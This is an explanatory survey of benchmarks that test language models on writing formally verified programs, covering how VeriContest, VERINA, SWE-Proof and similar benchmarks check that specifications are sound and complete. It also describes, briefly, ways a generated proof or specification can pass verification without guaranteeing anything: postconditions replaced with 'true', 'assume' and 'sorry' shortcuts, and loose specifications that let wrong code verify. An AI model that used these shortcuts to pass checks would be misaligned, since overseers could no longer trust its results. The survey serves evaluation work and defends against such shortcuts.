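# Benchmarks of verified programs written by language models: how their specifications are checked

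## What a verified program proves, and how a specification can be wrong

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program must do. A tool called a verifier checks the proof automatically. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) notes that high cost long confined the method to safety-critical software. Large language models may change that. They already write working code from English descriptions, and researchers now ask them to write the specification and the proof as well.

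Several research groups have built benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how well models do this. One benchmark, *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,006 programming problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites that run submitted solutions against hidden tests. Each problem comes with a statement in English, a program in the language Rust, a specification, and a proof that Verus, a verifier for Rust, accepts.

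The verifier checks the program against the specification, not against the English problem statement. If the specification leaves out half of what the problem asks, a program that does only the other half still passes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerusEval* that a system that writes looser specifications can therefore look more successful than its rivals while guaranteeing no more. A benchmark's makers need other evidence that their specifications match the problems, and the scores are only as reliable as that evidence.

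### A small program, its specification and its proof

Given an array a of n integers in ascending order, possibly with repeats, and a target number k, the task is to return the first position of k, counting from zero, or −1 if k does not occur. For the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the answer is 1 if the target is 20 and −1 if it is 24. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to illustrate faulty specifications. The problem is also half of LeetCode problem 34, which Xie and colleagues print as their example.

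A specification has two parts. The precondition P defines which inputs the program must handle. The postcondition Q defines which outputs are right for each of those inputs. Here they are:

- P: a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever 0 ≤ i ≤ j < n.
- Q, for a result r: either r = −1 and no element of a equals k; or 0 ≤ r < n, a[r] = k, and no element before position r equals k.

Neither part mentions a method of searching. That is the program's business, and a binary search does it quickly by halving the range again and again:

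```
lo = 0; hi = n
while lo < hi:
    mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2        (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < k:  lo = mid + 1
    else:           hi = mid
if lo < n and a[lo] == k:  return lo
else:                      return -1
```

The loop is the hard part to verify because the verifier cannot determine in advance how many times it will run. The author therefore supplies a statement called a loop invariant. According to Verus' guide, an invariant must hold before the loop starts, still hold after each pass, and be strong enough when the loop ends to prove what the author wants. For the search above, a working invariant is that 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n, every element before position lo is less than k, and every element from position hi onward is at least k.

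On entry lo is 0 and hi is n, so the two claims about elements cover empty ranges and hold trivially. During a pass, suppose a[mid] is less than k. Because the array is in ascending order, everything up to mid is also less than k, and moving lo to mid + 1 keeps the invariant true. If a[mid] is at least k, so is everything after it, and moving hi to mid keeps the invariant true. The gap hi − lo shrinks on every pass, so the loop eventually stops, with lo equal to hi. Everything before that point is then less than k, and everything from it onward is at least k. If the element there equals k, it is the first occurrence; otherwise k is absent and −1 is the correct result.

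The Viper Project's *Binary Search*, a tutorial on verifying the same algorithm, first tries the invariant lo < hi, then weakens it to lo ≤ hi because the strict version fails after the loop's last pass. Verus checks a loop separately from the function around it, so the loop invariants must repeat that the array is in ascending order, as they do in Xie and colleagues' LeetCode 34 solution.

An invariant is part of the proof, and a mistake in it is fairly harmless. If the invariant is false or too weak, the proof fails and the author finds out. But the proof can still succeed if the precondition P or the postcondition Q is wrong.

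The verifier determines how much of the proof the author writes. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and Verus both turn the program and its annotations into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for proofs automatically. The author supplies invariants and other hints. Dafny's introductory guide warns that when the solver fails, either the code and the specification disagree or they agree and the tool could not prove it. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, the author builds the proof step by step in a script. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as more expressive and much more laborious. Ye and colleagues chose Lean partly because a model can identify which step of a Lean proof failed, whereas a solver's workings are hidden. The choice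 of verifier affects how hard proofs are to find but not whether the specification is the right one.

### What acceptance means

When a verifier accepts a program c with precondition P and postcondition Q, it has established this:

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, c(x))

For every input x that P allows, the output c(x) satisfies Q. Logicians write this statement as {P} c {Q} and call it a Hoare triple. Strictly, a Hoare triple covers only inputs on which the program halts. Proving that the program always halts is an extra step, done above using the shrinking gap hi − lo. The proof covers every array that P allows, while tests check only a few.

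The guarantee holds only if the proof contains no shortcuts. Verus's `assume` command makes the solver accept a statement without proof. The chapter *Preconditions (requires clauses)* in the Verus guide shows that assuming a falsehood lets one "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5. Lean's `sorry` placeholder stands in for a missing proof. VeriContest and VERINA reject proofs that use these shortcuts.

Even an honest proof covers only P and Q. Dafny's guide says the tool proves that code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" In the guide's example, a function should return the absolute value of a number, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. The usual implementation verifies, and so does a program that always returns 0.

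In the extreme case, a specification is vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it. This happens if P is never true or Q is always true. Wang and colleagues could prove this defect for only 104 of 7,081 model-written programs that Verus had accepted. A single missing clause is harder to spot. In one of their cases, the task was to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated specification required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

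### Sound and complete specifications

Two definitions separate the ways in which a specification can miss its problem. Let D(x) mean that the problem allows x as an input, and R(x, y) that y is a right answer to x. A program c is correct if R(x, c(x)) holds for every x in D. It satisfies the specification if Q(x, c(x)) holds for every x that P allows. Xie and colleagues then define:

- A specification is sound if every correct program satisfies it.
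- A specification is complete if every program that satisfies it is correct.

Written out, soundness is the following implication, for all programs c, and completeness is the same implication with the middle arrow reversed:

[∀x: D(x) ⇒ R(x, c(x))] ⇒ [∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, c(x))]

If the precondition is exactly right, so that P and D coincide, then soundness and completeness depend only on Q. The specification is sound exactly when Q accepts every right output. If Q rejects a right output y for an input x, any correct program can be altered to return y on x, and the altered program is still correct but no longer satisfies the specification. The specification is complete exactly when Q accepts only right outputs. If Q accepts a wrong output y for x, any program that satisfies the specification can be altered to return y on x, and the altered program still verifies but is wrong.

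Agarwal and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure for the array search. If Q omits the part that permits −1, the specification is unsound. For the target 24 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the right answer is −1, but Q then rejects −1 and every other answer, so no program can pass verification.

The specification is incomplete if Q keeps the −1 case but no longer requires that nothing before position r equals k. Position 3 then satisfies Q for the target 20, because a[3] is 20, even though the first 20 is at position 1. A program that always returned the last occurrence would verify.

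### Why preconditions work the other way round

A stricter postcondition makes a specification more demanding, but a stricter precondition makes it less demanding, because the program may do anything on inputs the precondition excludes. Verus assumes the precondition holds when it checks a function's body, so it does not check what the function does on those inputs.

Suppose someone writing P for the array search mistakenly uses "<" instead of "≤", so that each element must be strictly greater than the one before. This excludes every array with repeats. A simpler binary search that stops as soon as it finds the target then satisfies Q on every input P allows, because in an array without repeats any occurrence is the first. A verifier will accept this program. But on [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with target 20, it checks the middle element first and returns 2 instead of 1. A precondition that excludes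 valid inputs therefore makes the specification incomplete, because code that is wrong only on those inputs still verifies.

The opposite mistake is to omit the ordering requirement. P then allows [3, 2, 3], which is not a valid input to the problem. Run the original binary search on it with target 2. The search looks at position 1, finds an element that is not less than 2, and moves left. At position 0 it finds 3, moves left again, and returns −1. But 2 occurs at position 1, so −1 violates Q and the proof fails. The specification is unsound because a correct solution to the problem as posed can't be verified against it. A left-to-right scan would still verify, since it needs no ordering, so one verified program does not show that a specification is sound. This matters for the argument from accepted code.

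In ordinary software, an overly strict precondition tends to be noticed because other code calls the function. The Verus guide has a function that multiplies a small integer by eight and, to avoid overflow, accepts only arguments from −16 to 15. Calling it with 20 produces an error. In a benchmark, no other code calls the solution to a competition problem, so no error reveals that its precondition excludes inputs it should allow.

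A specification's precondition and postcondition can both be wrong. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a model-written specification for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The postcondition covers only lowercase input and requires only that the result be some capital letter, so a method that turned every lowercase letter into Q would pass. The precondition excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the method should handle. The verifier OpenJML accepts the specification anyway. The postcondition needs strengthening and the precondition needs weakening, but in the terms above both faults are failures of completeness, because each lets wrong code through.

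### How papers use the two words

Researchers have not settled on these meanings. The table shows what "sound" means in five papers when it describes a postcondition or a precondition.

| Paper | Benchmark or system | A postcondition is "sound" if it accepts | A precondition is "sound" if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | VeriContest | every right output | only valid inputs |
| Feng and colleagues | LeetProof | every right output | every valid input |
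| Agarwal and colleagues | Verus-SpecGym | only right outputs | only valid inputs |
| Ye and colleagues | VERINA | only right outputs | every valid input |
| Wang and colleagues | VerusEval | only right outputs | every valid input |

For "complete", exchange "every" and "only" (Feng and colleagues define it for postconditions alone). All four possible combinations occur.

There is some logic to these differences in usage. Xie and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both start from the set of programs that a specification lets through, but they assign the two terms in opposite ways. For Ye and colleagues, a sound specification covers only correct programs. A stricter precondition lets more programs through, whereas a stricter postcondition lets fewer through, so the meaning of "sound" flips between the two columns. Wang and colleagues reach the same arrangement as VERINA by counting an input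 and output as accepted whenever the input fails the precondition. Agarwal and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, look at what each clause accepts on its own, so "sound" keeps the same meaning in both columns.

Agarwal and colleagues explain that if soundness fails, a verified program may be incorrect, and that if completeness fails, a correct program may not verify. When each clause is read separately, this is true of postconditions but reversed for preconditions. Their own example of an "incomplete" precondition is the one that requires strictly increasing arrays, and it lets incorrect programs verify.

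Even a single paper can use "sound" inconsistently. Feng and colleagues, whose LeetProof system has a model write the specification, the program and the proof, define a sound postcondition as one that accepts all intended outputs. They then report two generated postconditions that impose an unstated restriction, such as a rule for breaking ties, and call these "still sound". These postconditions are not sound by that definition, because they reject some intended outputs. Feng and colleagues seem to mean that any program that verifies against them is correct, which is completeness.

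From here on, "sound" and "complete" have the same meanings as in VeriContest. Lahiri (2024) had already used them this way for postconditions in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*. Results from papers that use the terms differently are restated to match.

### Why no tool can settle the question

Both definitions depend on D, the valid inputs, and R, the right answers. Nobody has these in a form that a machine can use, because the intended behaviour, unlike the specification and the program, exists only in prose. Lahiri concludes that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what its user meant, because one side of the comparison is informal. Writing D and R in logic produces a second specification, which someone must also check against the prose. Wang and colleagues, who compare generated specifications with reference ones, acknowledge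 that their verdicts are only as reliable as the references.

Prose can also have more than one meaning. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri's 2024 paper examined a collection of programs in which GPT-4 had written both the Dafny code and the specification. For a task that called for the second reading, GPT-4 had specified the first. When the specification and the code share a misreading, the code satisfies the specification and the verifier reports no error. In this case, human reviewers had caught the error and labelled the specification wrong.

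Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. Competition problems offer a partial substitute for the user's judgment. Their setters have decided which outputs are correct for a finite number of inputs, and an online judge checks any submitted program against those decisions.

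## How the problems, programs and proofs are put together

Each VeriContest problem needed a specification, a program and a proof, and the method of producing them determined which problems ended up in the benchmark.

### From 91 hand-written problems to 1,006

Xie and colleagues began with 91 seed problems, 81 from LeetCode and 10 from Codeforces. Four people with a background in Verus wrote the specification for each problem, then the Rust program, then the proof, all by hand. They submitted each program to the online judge and ran the whole file through Verus. They also tried to write specifications that programs using different algorithms could satisfy.

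The seed problems then became reference material for a coding agent, a language model that can run tools and act on the results. The agent was GitHub Copilot running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The team gave it lemmas (helper facts with proofs) that it could reuse, notes on syntax, proof templates, and an index of the example proofs by type of algorithm. For each new problem, the agent worked through four steps:

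1. It read the problem statement and five top-rated solutions posted by users, and rejected the problem if a solution needed something Verus does not support, such as floating-point arithmetic or a priority queue.
2. It wrote the specification from the problem statement.
3. It wrote an efficient Rust program, taking the algorithm from the users' solutions.
4. It wrote a proof and repaired it whenever Verus rejected it.

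If the agent had no accepted proof after 20 minutes, an expert either gave it specific advice or finished the proof by hand. If this had not succeeded after another 20 minutes, the team dropped the problem. For the remaining problems, experts checked that the judge accepted the code, reviewed the specification and ran Verus again.

The specification comes from the English statement and the program from solutions that people wrote, so a misreading of the statement is less likely to end up in both. The two aren't fully independent, because the same agent writes both and has already looked at five solutions during screening.

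LeetCode and Codeforces do not publish their hidden tests, so the team used the verified programs to generate its own tests, including wrong answers that a good postcondition should reject.

Besides the statement, specification, program and proof, a finished entry contains starter code, the two sets of tests, and metadata such as difficulty and topic. The median program has 33 lines and the median proof has 94, while the longest proof has 1,769. The median specification has 26 lines, nearly as many as the median program, which is too long for a reviewer to check at a glance.

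### The problems that dropped out

Most of the problems that the team looked at did not make it into the benchmark:

| Stage | LeetCode | Codeforces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 3,106 | 548 | 3,654 |
| Excluded at screening | 2,153 | 141 | 2,294 |
| Attempted | 953 | 407 | 1,360 |
| No proof within the time limits | 231 | 123 | 354 |
| Accepted | 722 | 284 | 1,006 |

Most exclusions at screening were due to the tool's limits. Of the 2,294 problems, 1,019 needed unsupported features and 897 needed complex data structures.

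Among the 354 problems that failed later, the largest group (159, or 44.9%) needed a proof that a greedy or dynamic-programming algorithm finds the best answer. A greedy algorithm takes the option that looks best at each step, and dynamic programming combines answers to smaller versions of the problem. The programs are often short, but the postcondition requires that no other solution be better, so the proof must cover every alternative, including those the program never computes. A typical proof for a greedy algorithm starts from an arbitrary best solution and shows that the greedy choices can replace its choices one by one without making it worse. Complex data structures accounted for another 95 failures, and mathematics and number theory for 82.

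Filtering removed Hard problems at a much higher rate than Easy ones. LeetCode rates 23.7% of the candidate problems as Hard, but that share fell to 16.3% after screening and to 8.4% (61 of 722) in the finished benchmark. The share of Easy problems rose from 25.8% to 40.2% and then to 49.7%. These figures imply that about 155 Hard problems reached the proving stage and about 94 of them failed there, compared with about 24 of 383 Easy ones. Filtering also reduced the share of Codeforces problems rated 1,400 to 1,900, from 48.6% to 19.0%. The team had excluded problems rated above 1,900 from the start.

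VeriContest is therefore a collection of problems that an agent, with expert help, could prove in about 40 minutes. A model would probably score lower on an unfiltered set. Findings about specifications may not hold for an unfiltered set either, because many problems with hard optimality proofs are missing, and these tend to have intricate postconditions. Some of the 354 failures may also have been specification errors. If a specification requires something that the accepted program does not do, no proof exists, and the attempt runs out of time just as it would on a hard problem.

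### Other ways to get specifications

People wrote the specifications for VERINA's 189 problems and CLEVER's 161 by hand, in Lean. CLEVER's problems come from HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python exercises. VERINA also reuses older material, including a linear search from Clover, a small collection of Dafny programs. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems in both as often algorithmically easy. According to Xie and colleagues, neither benchmark supplies reference proofs. Without a reference proof, a specification may ask for something no program can do, and nobody finds out until they study the failures.

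Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They use "vericoding" to mean writing a program and its proof from a given specification. They took many tasks from existing verification benchmarks, including VERINA and CLEVER, and deleted the programs and proofs so that a model would have to supply them. For tasks that existed only as coding exercises or library documentation, a language model wrote the specification.

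Bursuc and colleagues then had language models translate tasks between the three languages. If the verifier rejected a translation, the model received the error messages and tried again. A second model compared each translation with its source to look for tricks such as replacing a postcondition with "true", and people inspected a random sample. After checks on compilation, format and quality, 10,868 specifications remained. They also released the other specifications, as material for research on repairing specifications.

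The collection is less varied than its total number of tasks suggests. HumanEval's exercises count three times, once per language, for 487 tasks. A set of 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers comes from only 13 functions, combined with different helper functions. More than a third of the collection (4,715 tasks) comes from one earlier Lean benchmark, FVAPPS.

Zhao and colleagues made a much smaller benchmark, AlgoVeri, to fix a weakness of translated collections, in which the "same" task can be far harder in one language than in another. In their example, the task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest sequence of increasing numbers that can be picked from a list without changing their order. In the vericoding benchmark, the Lean version requires exactly this length, while the Dafny and Verus versions only require a number between zero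 and the length of the list.

AlgoVeri has 77 textbook algorithms, including red-black trees, shortest paths and maximum flow, and experts wrote matching specifications for each in Dafny, Verus and Lean. For the longest increasing subsequence problem, all three versions first define a valid choice of positions as one where the positions increase and lie within the list, and the numbers at those positions also increase. The postcondition then requires that no valid choice is longer than the result, which prevents a program from returning 1 for every non-empty list. It also requires that some valid choice has exactly that length, which prevents a program from returning a number that is too large, such as a million.

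The versions match closely but not perfectly. The Verus version takes 32-bit integers, whereas the Dafny and Lean versions take integers of any size. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that a shared style can make the Lean specifications awkward by Lean's standards. Still, the comparison between languages is much fairer than before. Google's Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of the problems in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. These figures exclude solutions that verified but that another model judged to use a different algorithm from the one requested. With those solutions included, the Dafny score was 55.8%.

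Zhao and colleagues checked the specifications mainly through expert review. For some of the hardest tasks, they also split the specification into clauses and proved in Lean that each clause can be satisfied and that removing any one of them allows unintended behaviour. These proofs are evidence against superfluous or self-contradictory clauses, but they do not rule out two clauses that contradict each other. A complete reference proof would rule this out.

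All of these benchmarks use self-contained problems. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from bug reports and feature requests in real software projects. The table compares the six approaches.

| Benchmark | Source of the specifications | Language | Size | Reference proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriContest | 91 by hand; the rest by an agent from the problem statements, with expert review | Rust with Verus | 1,006 problems | Yes |
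| VERINA | Written by hand | Lean | 189 problems | No |
| CLEVER | Written by hand | Lean | 161 problems | No |
| Vericoding benchmark | Earlier benchmarks, model translations, and model-written specifications | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 12,504 specifications | No |
| AlgoVeri | Written by experts to match across languages | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 77 algorithms | Task files leave them blank |
| SWE-Proof | Written by an agent from the issue, the developers' fix and the tests | Nagini (for Python), Velvet, Lean | 500 issues, extended to a second set | Yes |

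### SWE-Proof: real software without an online judge

SWE-Proof builds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the fix the developers adopted and with tests, which a model under evaluation doesn't see. This kind of code has no online judge, so the developers' fix and tests have to serve as the standard for correctness.

One issue concerns the plotting library Matplotlib. In some histograms, the axis does not stretch to fit the whole plot because the code calculates the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification for the fix requires the tight bounding box of all the points, which means that every point lies inside the box and each side touches at least one point. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would satisfy the specification.

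An agent writes these specifications with access to the fix, the faulty code and the tests. It considers whether a program could satisfy the specification and still fail a test that the fix should pass, which would mean the specification is too weak. It then translates the fixed and faulty code into the verifier's language. Ma and colleagues do this separately for three tools: Nagini, a verifier for Python; Velvet, a verifier built inside Lean; and Lean itself.

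The changed code usually calls other functions in the project, and verifying all of those and everything they call would be impractical. For functions that the fix doesn't change, the agent can write an axiom, a statement that the proof assumes is true. In the Matplotlib case, the axiom is that a function that thins out points returns exactly the original points, in order, when it is set to keep them all.

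Each axiom is tested in two ways. A program called a fuzzer runs the real function on many inputs, and the axiom is revised if any result contradicts it. The verifier also tries to complete the proof using the axiom, and if the proof fails, the axiom is revised because it is too weak. An axiom may omit facts about the function but must not include anything false. In an issue from Django, a web framework, the axiom for deleting a database row deliberately omits the conditions under which the database refuses the request. If it included them, a program could behave differently in those cases and still verify.

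The number of assumptions depends heavily on the tool. On the same 500 issues, Nagini needed 264 axioms, Velvet 80 and Lean only 3, because Lean can usually define the called function outright. For 350 of the issues, no tool needed an axiom.

Each candidate then has to pass a series of checks, which Ma and colleagues call gates. Some gates are mechanical, and in others language models search for a counterexample.

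- **Fixed and faulty code:** The verifier must accept the fixed version and reject the faulty one. It must also reject most variants made by changing a single operator in the fixed version.
- **Honest proofs:** The proof may not contain placeholders such as Lean's `sorry`, and it may import only approved libraries.
- **Axioms:** Auditors test every axiom against the real function, running in the project's own environment, and confirm that the fix does not alter that function.
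- **Match with the repository:** A runnable version of the translated program must agree with the repaired project code on at least 100,000 generated inputs. An auditor also compares the translation with the developers' fix step by step.
- **Soundness and completeness:** Some auditors look for inputs on which the specification disagrees with the repaired code. Others try to write a wrong program that verifies. A lasting set of correct and faulty programs, each labelled with the verdict it should receive, makes these attacks repeatable. The set has 16,118 programs for the 500 issues, and every one receives the right verdict.
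- **Leaks:** The specification shown to a model must not give away the fix.

A further check confirms that the developers' fix passes the original tests.

People did little of this checking. Ma and colleagues inspected some instances by hand and found them correct, but they consider it infeasible to inspect them all. The comparison with the repository is weakest for Velvet and Lean, because the version that runs on the 100,000 inputs is a Python translation written by an agent. An error in that translation could hide a mismatch.

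SWE-Proof's checks tie a specification more closely to the accepted fix than to the English description of the issue. For example, an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, proposed capping certain thresholds at 1. The developers instead put infinity at the start of the list of thresholds, and the tests check for infinity. The specification follows the developers' fix, so someone who had read only the issue would probably call it wrong.

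The developers' fix is a better standard than the tests alone. For the median issue, only one test checks whether the bug is gone, and about 50 others check that nothing else broke. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed all the tests on 85.0% of the issues, but only 58.2% still counted as solved after auditors searched for inputs on which its patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes.

Giving the model SWE-Proof's specification raised the share that passed the tests to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the tool. Having the model write its own specification made almost no difference. When Ma and colleagues tested specification writing separately, only 56% of the model's specifications passed the audit. The most common fault was constraining only some of the functions involved in the issue, which left the specification incomplete.

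SWE-Proof kept all 500 issues, whereas VeriContest kept 1,006 of 3,654 problems. One reason is that the fixes in SWE-Proof are small. Under Nagini, a specification covers 1.4 functions on average. Another is that SWE-Proof can assume facts about code that would take too much work to verify.

Ma and colleagues tried the method on 266 Python issues from SWE-bench Pro, where the fixes are about ten times as large. For 22 of the issues, none of the three tools could produce an acceptable specification. Sixteen of these fixes only moved or renamed code, and the others changed, for example, a function's parameters or the type of a container. The code computes the same values before and after these changes, so both versions satisfy a specification about values, and the specification fails the first gate.

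### Problems that models may have seen before

LeetCode and Codeforces problems are public, and so are many solutions to them. A model may therefore have seen a problem during training and recall the answer instead of working it out, which researchers call contamination.

Xie and colleagues measured how much of VeriContest appears word for word in the Rust portion of The Stack, a large collection of public source code. They split each specification, program and proof into tokens (names, numbers and punctuation marks) and calculated what share of the ten-token sequences appears in the 2.7 million Rust files.

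| Part | Average overlap | Entries with more than 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 28.1% | 83 of 1,006 |
| Specification | 6.1% | 0 |
| Proof | 0.7% | 0 |

Eleven programs overlap by more than 80%, all of them short, standard solutions that different people would write similarly. The low figure for proofs is expected, since the team and its agent wrote them for the benchmark.

These numbers show that the specifications and proofs could not simply be copied from that collection. They are weaker evidence about the algorithms, because renaming one variable breaks every ten-token match that contains it, and a model that has seen a solution in Python or C++ can rewrite it in Rust without producing a match. VeriContest's own programs take their algorithms from users' solutions, so models may well know many of them. Knowing an algorithm helps only indirectly with writing its specification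 or proof.

Models are more likely to have seen proofs for tasks in the vericoding benchmark, because many of those tasks come from public benchmarks that include proofs, which remain online after being deleted from the tasks. Bursuc and colleagues count 6,174 tasks as new, but that number includes translations of existing ones. VeriContest may also lose its advantage, because Xie and colleagues offer it as training data as well as a test, and a model trained on it will have seen its specifications and proofs.

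## What accepted code plus a proof shows about the specification

Every VeriContest entry contains a program that an online judge accepted and a proof, checked by Verus, that the program satisfies the specification. Xie and colleagues take the judge's acceptance as confirmation, independent of the specification, that the program is correct. From this and the proof, they conclude that the specification is sound with respect to the intended behaviour, meaning that every correct program satisfies it.

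Accepted code plus a proof rules out many errors in the specification. If a postcondition rejects every possible answer to some input, no program can be proved to satisfy it. The array-search postcondition that omitted the −1 case had this fault. If a postcondition accepts only wrong answers to some input, a correct program cannot be proved to satisfy it either, because the program never returns those answers.

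However, soundness is a claim about every correct program, and the evidence concerns only one.

### From one program to every program

As before, D(x) means that the problem allows x as an input, and R(x, y) means that y is a right answer to x. P and Q are the precondition and postcondition, and c is the program that the judge accepted. The proof establishes:

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, c(x))

For the specification to be sound, the same must hold for every other correct program d:

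∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, d(x))

Xie and colleagues do not spell out the step from c to d. It is valid if three conditions hold:

- The judged program is right on every valid input, including those outside the hidden tests: D(x) ⇒ R(x, c(x)) for all x.
- The precondition allows only valid inputs: P(x) ⇒ D(x) for all x.
- Each valid input has only one right answer: if R(x, y) and R(x, z), then y = z.

To see why, let d be any correct program and x any input that P allows. P allows only valid inputs, and both programs are right on valid inputs, so c(x) and d(x) are both right answers to x. There is only one right answer, so d(x) equals c(x). The proof shows that Q accepts c(x), so Q also accepts d(x). This holds for every such d and x, so the specification is sound.

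A specification can be sound even if one of these conditions fails. For example, a problem may have several right answers, and its postcondition may accept them all. But the accepted code and the proof concern the answers of a single program, so they show only that the postcondition accepts at least one right answer to every input that the precondition allows.

### Problems with several right answers

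Suppose the array search problem allowed any position of k, but the postcondition still required the first. For k = 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the correct answers would be 1, 2 and 3. The original binary search returns 1, so the judge accepts it. Verus also accepts it, because neither the program nor the specification has changed.

The simpler binary search, which stops as soon as it finds the target, returns 2. That answer is correct, and the judge would accept this program too. But the postcondition rejects 2 because 20 also occurs at position 1, so no proof of this program can succeed. The specification is unsound even though the judge and the verifier both accepted the entry.

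An author who has read a solution can easily make this mistake by specifying what the solution returns instead of what the problem requires. Feng and colleagues found unstated tie-breaking rules of this kind in LeetProof's output.

Problems that ask for a number, such as a count or a lowest cost, have one right answer per input, but those that ask for an object, such as a route or an arrangement, often have several. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) explains that Codeforces evaluates answers to such problems with a special judge, code that checks each output, because comparing outputs with a single reference is inadequate. These problems aren't rare. *CodeHacker* (2026) drew 1,000 problems with special judges from a single collection, though some problems have one for other reasons, such as checking the output's format.

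Some VeriContest problems need a checker of this kind. Xie and colleagues mention them only when they describe VeriContest Lite, a 300-problem subset for cheaper evaluation. They exclude these problems from Lite so that anyone can score outputs by exact comparison. They also exclude problems that contain images or links, refer to another problem, or have slow reference solutions. Together, these filters leave 914 of the 1,006 problems. If the filters caught every problem that needs a checker, at most 92 (9%) need one, and the rest have one right answer per input.

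For the rest, the way Xie and colleagues build their tests could make matters worse. They run altered versions of the reference program and count any output that differs from the reference output as wrong. In the any-position search, the output 2 would enter the test set as a wrong answer. A sound postcondition accepts 2, so the test would mark the postcondition as incomplete, and Xie and colleagues send such postconditions back to the agent for revision. The agent could then add the first-position rule. The reference program satisfies that rule, so Verus would accept the revised entry even though its specification would now be unsound.

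Xie and colleagues describe no exception for problems with several right answers, but they ask their expert reviewers to look for constraints that come from one implementation rather than from the problem. A careful reviewer would notice the first-position rule. For these problems, soundness depends more on that review than on the proof.

Agarwal and colleagues use a more direct test. Codeforces lets contestants "hack" a rival's program by proposing an input that might break it. When the input is valid, Agarwal and colleagues record the attacked program's output. If Codeforces' checker accepts that output, they add it to the answers that a postcondition must accept. Different contestants' programs may return different correct answers, so these outputs can expose a postcondition that allows only one. VeriContest could include a similar test. Its agent already reads the five top-rated solutions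 for each problem, and these could be run on the test inputs to see whether the postcondition accepts their outputs.

### Preconditions that allow invalid inputs

Suppose the task is to add up at most 1,000 numbers, each between −1,000 and 1,000, and return the total as a 64-bit integer. The postcondition correctly requires the result to equal the sum. The precondition limits the length of the list but omits the limits on the numbers, so each number can be any 32-bit integer.

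The judged program keeps its running total in 64 bits. The largest total that the precondition allows is about two trillion, which fits easily, so the program is correct even on the invalid inputs. Both the judge and Verus accept it.

A second program keeps its running total in 32 bits and converts it to 64 bits at the end. It is also correct, because the total of a valid list is always between minus one million and one million. But the precondition allows invalid lists such as [2,147,483,647, 1], whose total is one more than the largest 32-bit integer. Verus checks for overflow, so it rejects the program. The specification is therefore unsound, even though every valid input has exactly one right answer.

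The proof partly tests the precondition. If the judged program had used 32-bit integers, its proof would have failed and the author would have found the missing limits. But the proof exposes a missing requirement only if the judged program depends on it. In the array search, proving a binary search correct would reveal that the precondition fails to require a sorted array, while proving a left-to-right scan correct would not.

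An online judge's time limit helps here, because fast algorithms usually depend on more of the problem's guarantees about its input, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. *AutoCode* (2025), which generates tests for competition problems, describes it as a common issue that programs with the wrong time complexity pass weak tests. LeetCode 34 requires a search in logarithmic time, but its arrays have at most 100,000 elements, which a computer can scan in a small fraction of a second. If the judge accepted a scan, the scan would also verify against a precondition that doesn't require the array to be sorted.

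Mistakes in preconditions do occur. When two experts compared each VeriContest precondition with its problem, they found 14 that needed correction.

### Nothing follows about completeness

Accepted code and a proof say nothing about whether a specification is complete, meaning that every program that satisfies it is correct. Suppose Verus has accepted program c with precondition P and postcondition Q. Replace Q with a looser postcondition Q′, which accepts everything that Q accepts and perhaps more. Replace P with a stricter precondition P′, which allows only some of the inputs that P allows. For every input x:

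P′(x) ⇒ P(x) ⇒ Q(x, c(x)) ⇒ Q′(x, c(x))

So c also satisfies the weaker specification. An author could delete the clauses of a postcondition one at a time, and the same program would satisfy every version, including the last, which accepts any output. It would also satisfy a specification whose precondition is never true. Both of these specifications are vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing, but they are sound because every correct program satisfies them. Xie and colleagues' conclusion is therefore true of both.

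LeetCode 1276 shows how a less obvious gap in a specification can go unnoticed. The task is to use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices by making two kinds of burger. Each burger takes one cheese slice, and a jumbo burger takes four tomato slices while a small one takes two. The program returns the number of each kind, or an empty list if no combination works. With 16 tomato slices and 7 cheese slices, the answer is one jumbo burger and six small ones.

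VeriContest's original specification for this problem allowed a two-entry result only if the numbers of slices permitted a solution, but it did not require two entries whenever a solution existed. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore have passed verification. The reviewers at first disagreed about whether the specification was faulty, then replaced the one-way implication with an "if and only if". A correct program satisfies both versions, so its acceptance could not distinguish them.

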